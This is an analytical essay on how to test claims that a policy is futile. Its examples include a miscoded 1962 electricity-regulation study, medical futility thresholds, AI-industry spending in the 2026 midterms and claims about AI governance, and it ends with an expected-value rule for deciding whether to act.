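### A famous zero that was a mistake

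The test of the effect's size is the hardest to apply, and a well-known 1962 study of electricity prices shows how it can go wrong. The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland asked whether state regulation of electricity companies had kept prices down. Most economists assumed it had, because an unregulated local monopoly could charge far more, but nobody had checked. In the early 1920s about a third of American states still had no regulation of this kind. Stigler and Friedland compared them with the other states, allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the supply of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices in the two groups differed by less than 5%, and the difference was statistically weak.

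Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later got the data from Friedland and reran the main calculations. In a 1993 Chicago Booth Review essay, he reports two errors. Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable that marked which states had regulation, and they had used base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones. Together, these errors made the effect look far too small. With them fixed, the same data implied that regulation had lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half.

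The correction didn't change the statistical significance, which was still weak. The errors had therefore shrunk the margin of error along with the estimate. Suppose the correct figure was a 25% price cut, give or take 30 points, so that the true effect could be anything from a 55% cut to a 5% rise. If a mistake divides everything by ten, the result becomes a 2.5% cut, give or take 3 points. That looks like proof that regulation does almost nothing, even though the data couldn't show whether it did nothing or a great deal.

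Other people need to have the data and to have repeated the calculation before a published estimate of near-zero effect can show that an oversight measure is futile. A result that is "not statistically significant" shows very little by itself, because a small or noisy study will often produce one even when the measure works.

The mistake went uncorrected for three decades, and the finding was influential. Stigler told colleagues and students in the early 1960s that regulation was bound to be mostly ineffective, because customers and capital could move elsewhere. Peltzman writes that the research that began with the 1962 study made economists less naive about regulation and prepared the way for the view that regulated companies capture their regulators. Stigler himself gradually dropped the futility claim as many studies found that regulation had large effects. In transport, for example, it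 typically raised prices and protected companies from competition.

The corrected figure doesn't settle whether electricity regulation was effective either. A 1972 survey of the research still concluded that regulation of monopolies was ineffective, and later work superseded both versions of the 1962 result.

### How many failures are enough

Doctors have tried to put a number on futility. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed calling a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. They didn't claim that this proved the treatment could never work. If a treatment succeeds at a true rate *r*, and cases are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is

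(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰

At a success rate of 3%, this comes to about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, then, a record of 0 in 100 is still compatible with a treatment that saves three patients in every hundred. Shorter records rule out much less:

| Failures in a row, with no successes | Highest success rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
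| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Policy records are usually at the top of this table. Five failed attempts to control a technology show, at best, that such attempts succeed less than about half the time. Even that estimate assumes the five cases resemble the new one and weren't chosen because they failed.

Whether 3% is low enough to ignore depends on how much the treatment harms the patient. Resuscitation is painful and can break ribs. If it works once in a hundred attempts, 99 patients go through it without benefit, mostly in their last hours. An incident-reporting law puts a much lighter burden on developers, and the harm it might prevent is much larger, so a 3% chance of success could easily justify it. A law that stopped all AI research would need a higher chance of success because it would impose a heavier burden.

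Medical trials also show that a treatment's apparent success can depend on which outcome researchers count. Many diabetes specialists promoted strict control of blood sugar because they assumed it would prevent heart disease. The treatment lowered blood sugar, but large trials found that it didn't reduce heart disease, and some found that it raised the risk of death. Similarly, a law might get every developer to publish a safety plan without making any model safer. Researchers would call that law a success if they counted safety plans, even though accident counts would lead them to call it futile.

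Some doctors wanted to drop the word "futility", partly because people disagreed about the goals of treatment. A ventilator that keeps a permanently unconscious patient alive is futile if the goal is recovery, but not if the goal is to keep the heart beating. The same confusion arises over AI laws, and stating a law's aim removes most of it.

### Does spending against a rule show that it works?

Spending by opponents looks like a seventh sign. If a company says a law would be useless and then pays to defeat it, the company presumably doesn't believe its own claim.

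*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. This includes money from both sides of the argument over AI rules, and the groups didn't spend all of it on candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on congressional races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides a slightly lower total into $27.9 million from groups that oppose strict rules and $44.4 million from groups that want them.

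The largest opponent, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Its backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent more than $8.1 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, while a rival network with money from Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent about two fifths of their primary money for or against this one candidate.

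*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests also spent tens of millions of dollars on state races in California that could decide the future of AI regulation there. Meta had a $65 million midterm fund, but *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that it had taken back $25 million by mid-October.

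The donations show that the donors expected AI rules to affect something they cared about, but not that the rules would make AI safer. Suppose a law would cost a developer $300 million in paperwork and delays. An $8 million campaign that lowers the law's chance of passing by five percentage points saves the developer $15 million on average, so it is a good investment whether the law would prevent a catastrophe or have no safety benefit.

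The spending can count against particular explanations of futility. If a critic says that developers will dodge a rule easily and cheaply, heavy spending by developers counts against that claim, since a rule that is cheap to dodge isn't worth $8 million to defeat. But if the critic says that foreign rivals will do whatever American companies are forbidden to do, we would expect American companies to spend heavily, because they would lose business even though the world would be no safer.

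The donors in the Bores race can't have been trying to avoid the RAISE Act's fine, because New York had already passed the law and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. They were more likely trying to warn other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of such spending as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. If so, the spending is evidence about the rules donors feared might come next, but little evidence about the one Bores wrote.

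The sums are also small relative to the companies' value. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and $27.9 million is less than 0.003% of that. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million in the same elections. Low spending wouldn't show that a rule was useless, though, since it can have other causes. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

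There may be little hypocrisy in spending money to oppose regulation. Gage summarises the opponents' view as that regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China, and people who believe rules do such harm have a consistent reason to spend money against them. The spending is a useful sign only when the same person also calls the rule ineffective, and even then it shows only that the person expects the rule to cost something.

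### Three claims put to the tests

Three common claims about AI do very differently:

| Test | Released weights can't be recalled | One country's rules change nothing | No US–China agreement is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names measure, aim, actor and time span | Nearly | No | No |
| Fails even if everyone expects success | Yes | Depends on the rule | Not shown |
| Leaves measurable traces | Yes | Yes | Few so far |
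| Effect near zero, narrow margin | Yes, by calculation | No | No estimate |
| Holds for the best version | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Makes dated predictions | Easy to add | Missing | Missing |

**Released weights cannot be recalled.** More fully, the claim is that no government could eliminate every working copy of a published model by ordering its withdrawal. The time span matters, because a developer who notices a mistake after ten minutes and three downloads might get the files back, but could not after a month and a million downloads.

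Expectations make no difference, since someone who wants to keep a file can keep it however confident the government is. The traces are easy to find, because anyone can look for copies on other sites after an order takes effect. There don't seem to be any published measurements of a recall, but arithmetic gives a fairly precise answer. Suppose only 1,000 people have a copy, and each is 99% likely to delete it. The chance that all of them do is

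0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000, and a single remaining copy is enough to make more.

The best version of an order to withdraw a widely downloaded model would apply worldwide and carry heavy penalties. It would reduce the number of copies, but removing them all would still depend on every owner obeying. A critic who thinks such orders are futile could predict that if any government issues one in 2027, a working copy of the model will still be on public download 30 days later. That futility claim is well supported, but it doesn't cover rules that apply before a model is released.

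The claim that one country's rules change nothing is plainly false for many rules, and it doesn't specify a rule, aim, country or date. A country that makes employers audit their hiring software, for example, can protect its own job applicants whatever happens abroad. The narrower claim worth testing is that American limits on training, adopted alone, would not change when someone, anywhere, first builds AI with a given dangerous capability.

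Even this version doesn't pass, because whoever is ahead can still gain time, up to the length of their lead, by holding back. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". It doesn't require anybody else to cooperate or to expect success. If estimates of the American lead ranged from two to nine months, they would be too imprecise to plan around, but they would still imply that restraint could gain some time.

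Faster releases by rivals, customers switching to foreign models, and training moving abroad would show the replaced share, which is the part of the delay that rivals cancel. The best-designed version of the measure goes well beyond a domestic limit, because a country that controls much of the chip supply can attach conditions to sales, somewhat as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

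Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because companies that may be unable to slow down separately can be made to do so together by their government.

Some futility claims would be correct. If a country with no frontier developers and few chips banned large training runs, developers elsewhere would replace close to 100% of the training it prevented. Anyone who makes the same claim about the United States should be willing to predict that a law delaying American frontier training by six months in 2027 would shift the date a named capability first appears anywhere in the world by no more than two weeks.

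The claim that no US–China agreement is possible is strictly about feasibility, and taken literally it is already false. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

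None of these agreements limits what anyone may build. A sceptic can therefore restate the claim as "the two countries won't sign an agreement before 2030 that limits frontier AI and includes inspections", which is specific and could well be true.

A futility judgment is still hard to confirm when it depends on what countries expect of each other, because the race may be an assurance game. In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country should rush if it expects its rival to rush, but if it expects its rival to wait, it should wait too unless it values winning very highly.

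Carlsmith also describes what would make the pessimists right. A government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what it expects its rival to do, and wouldn't want a mutual slowdown even if one were available. This could be the case now, but the current evidence is mostly of suspicion between rivals. The headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem, but the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other the same way when they signed the 1963 test ban.

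The US and China have never seriously negotiated limits on frontier AI, so there is no track record from which to estimate an agreement's chance of success. Nor has anybody tested the best-designed version. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on earlier cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify and where the limits are. These are proposals, so they don't show that an agreement would hold, but they do mean that a sceptic has to explain why inspections wouldn't help, rather than just point to mutual distrust.

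### Deciding whether to act

Few futility claims will pass every test, and legislators usually have to decide before the evidence is in. They can still use a simple rule. Act if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S* > *C*

where *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the chance that the measure adds, *S* is what success is worth, and *C* is the cost. The cost includes the burden on everyone the measure affects, and also whatever the same money and effort would have achieved in their best other use.

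Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise an AI law's chance of passing by two percentage points, and the law would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by half a point. The campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by

0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, so it saves 1,000 lives on average. If the law would cost companies $1 billion, the campaign adds 2% of that, or $20 million, to its own $10 million. The total is $30,000 for each life. American regulators often accept costs of several million dollars per life saved, so the campaign looks like a bargain, although many people would call a change of one in 10,000 futile.

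A campaign that isn't futile might still be the wrong one to fund. If another use of the $10 million would save 2,000 lives, the money should go there. For this reason, doctors distinguish futile treatments, which do nothing for the patient, from rationed ones, which would help but are withheld because the hospital has a better use for the bed. "This treaty campaign is a poor use of our time" may be a good argument for rationing, but it doesn't show that the campaign is futile.

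The rule also applies when it is uncertain whether a measure works. Suppose a legislator is 90% sure that an inspection scheme is futile, but sees a 10% chance that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. The expected cut is 0.3 percentage points, which could be worth a lot. The legislator can therefore have good reason to vote for the scheme even if it is probably futile.

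The same calculation has to include estimates of possible harm. If there is also a 10% chance that the scheme would raise the risk by three points, the expected benefit disappears. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could do a lot of good, but he also lists ways it could backfire. It might concentrate power over AI in a few hands, cede ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

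When every human life is at stake, almost any measure, even one whose effect is too small to estimate, passes a comparison with doing nothing, so that comparison is not much help. But measures can also be compared with each other. If an audit law, a treaty campaign and better security for model weights are all aimed at preventing the same catastrophe, *S* is the same for each and drops out. They can then be compared by how much each adds to the chance of success for the same cost.
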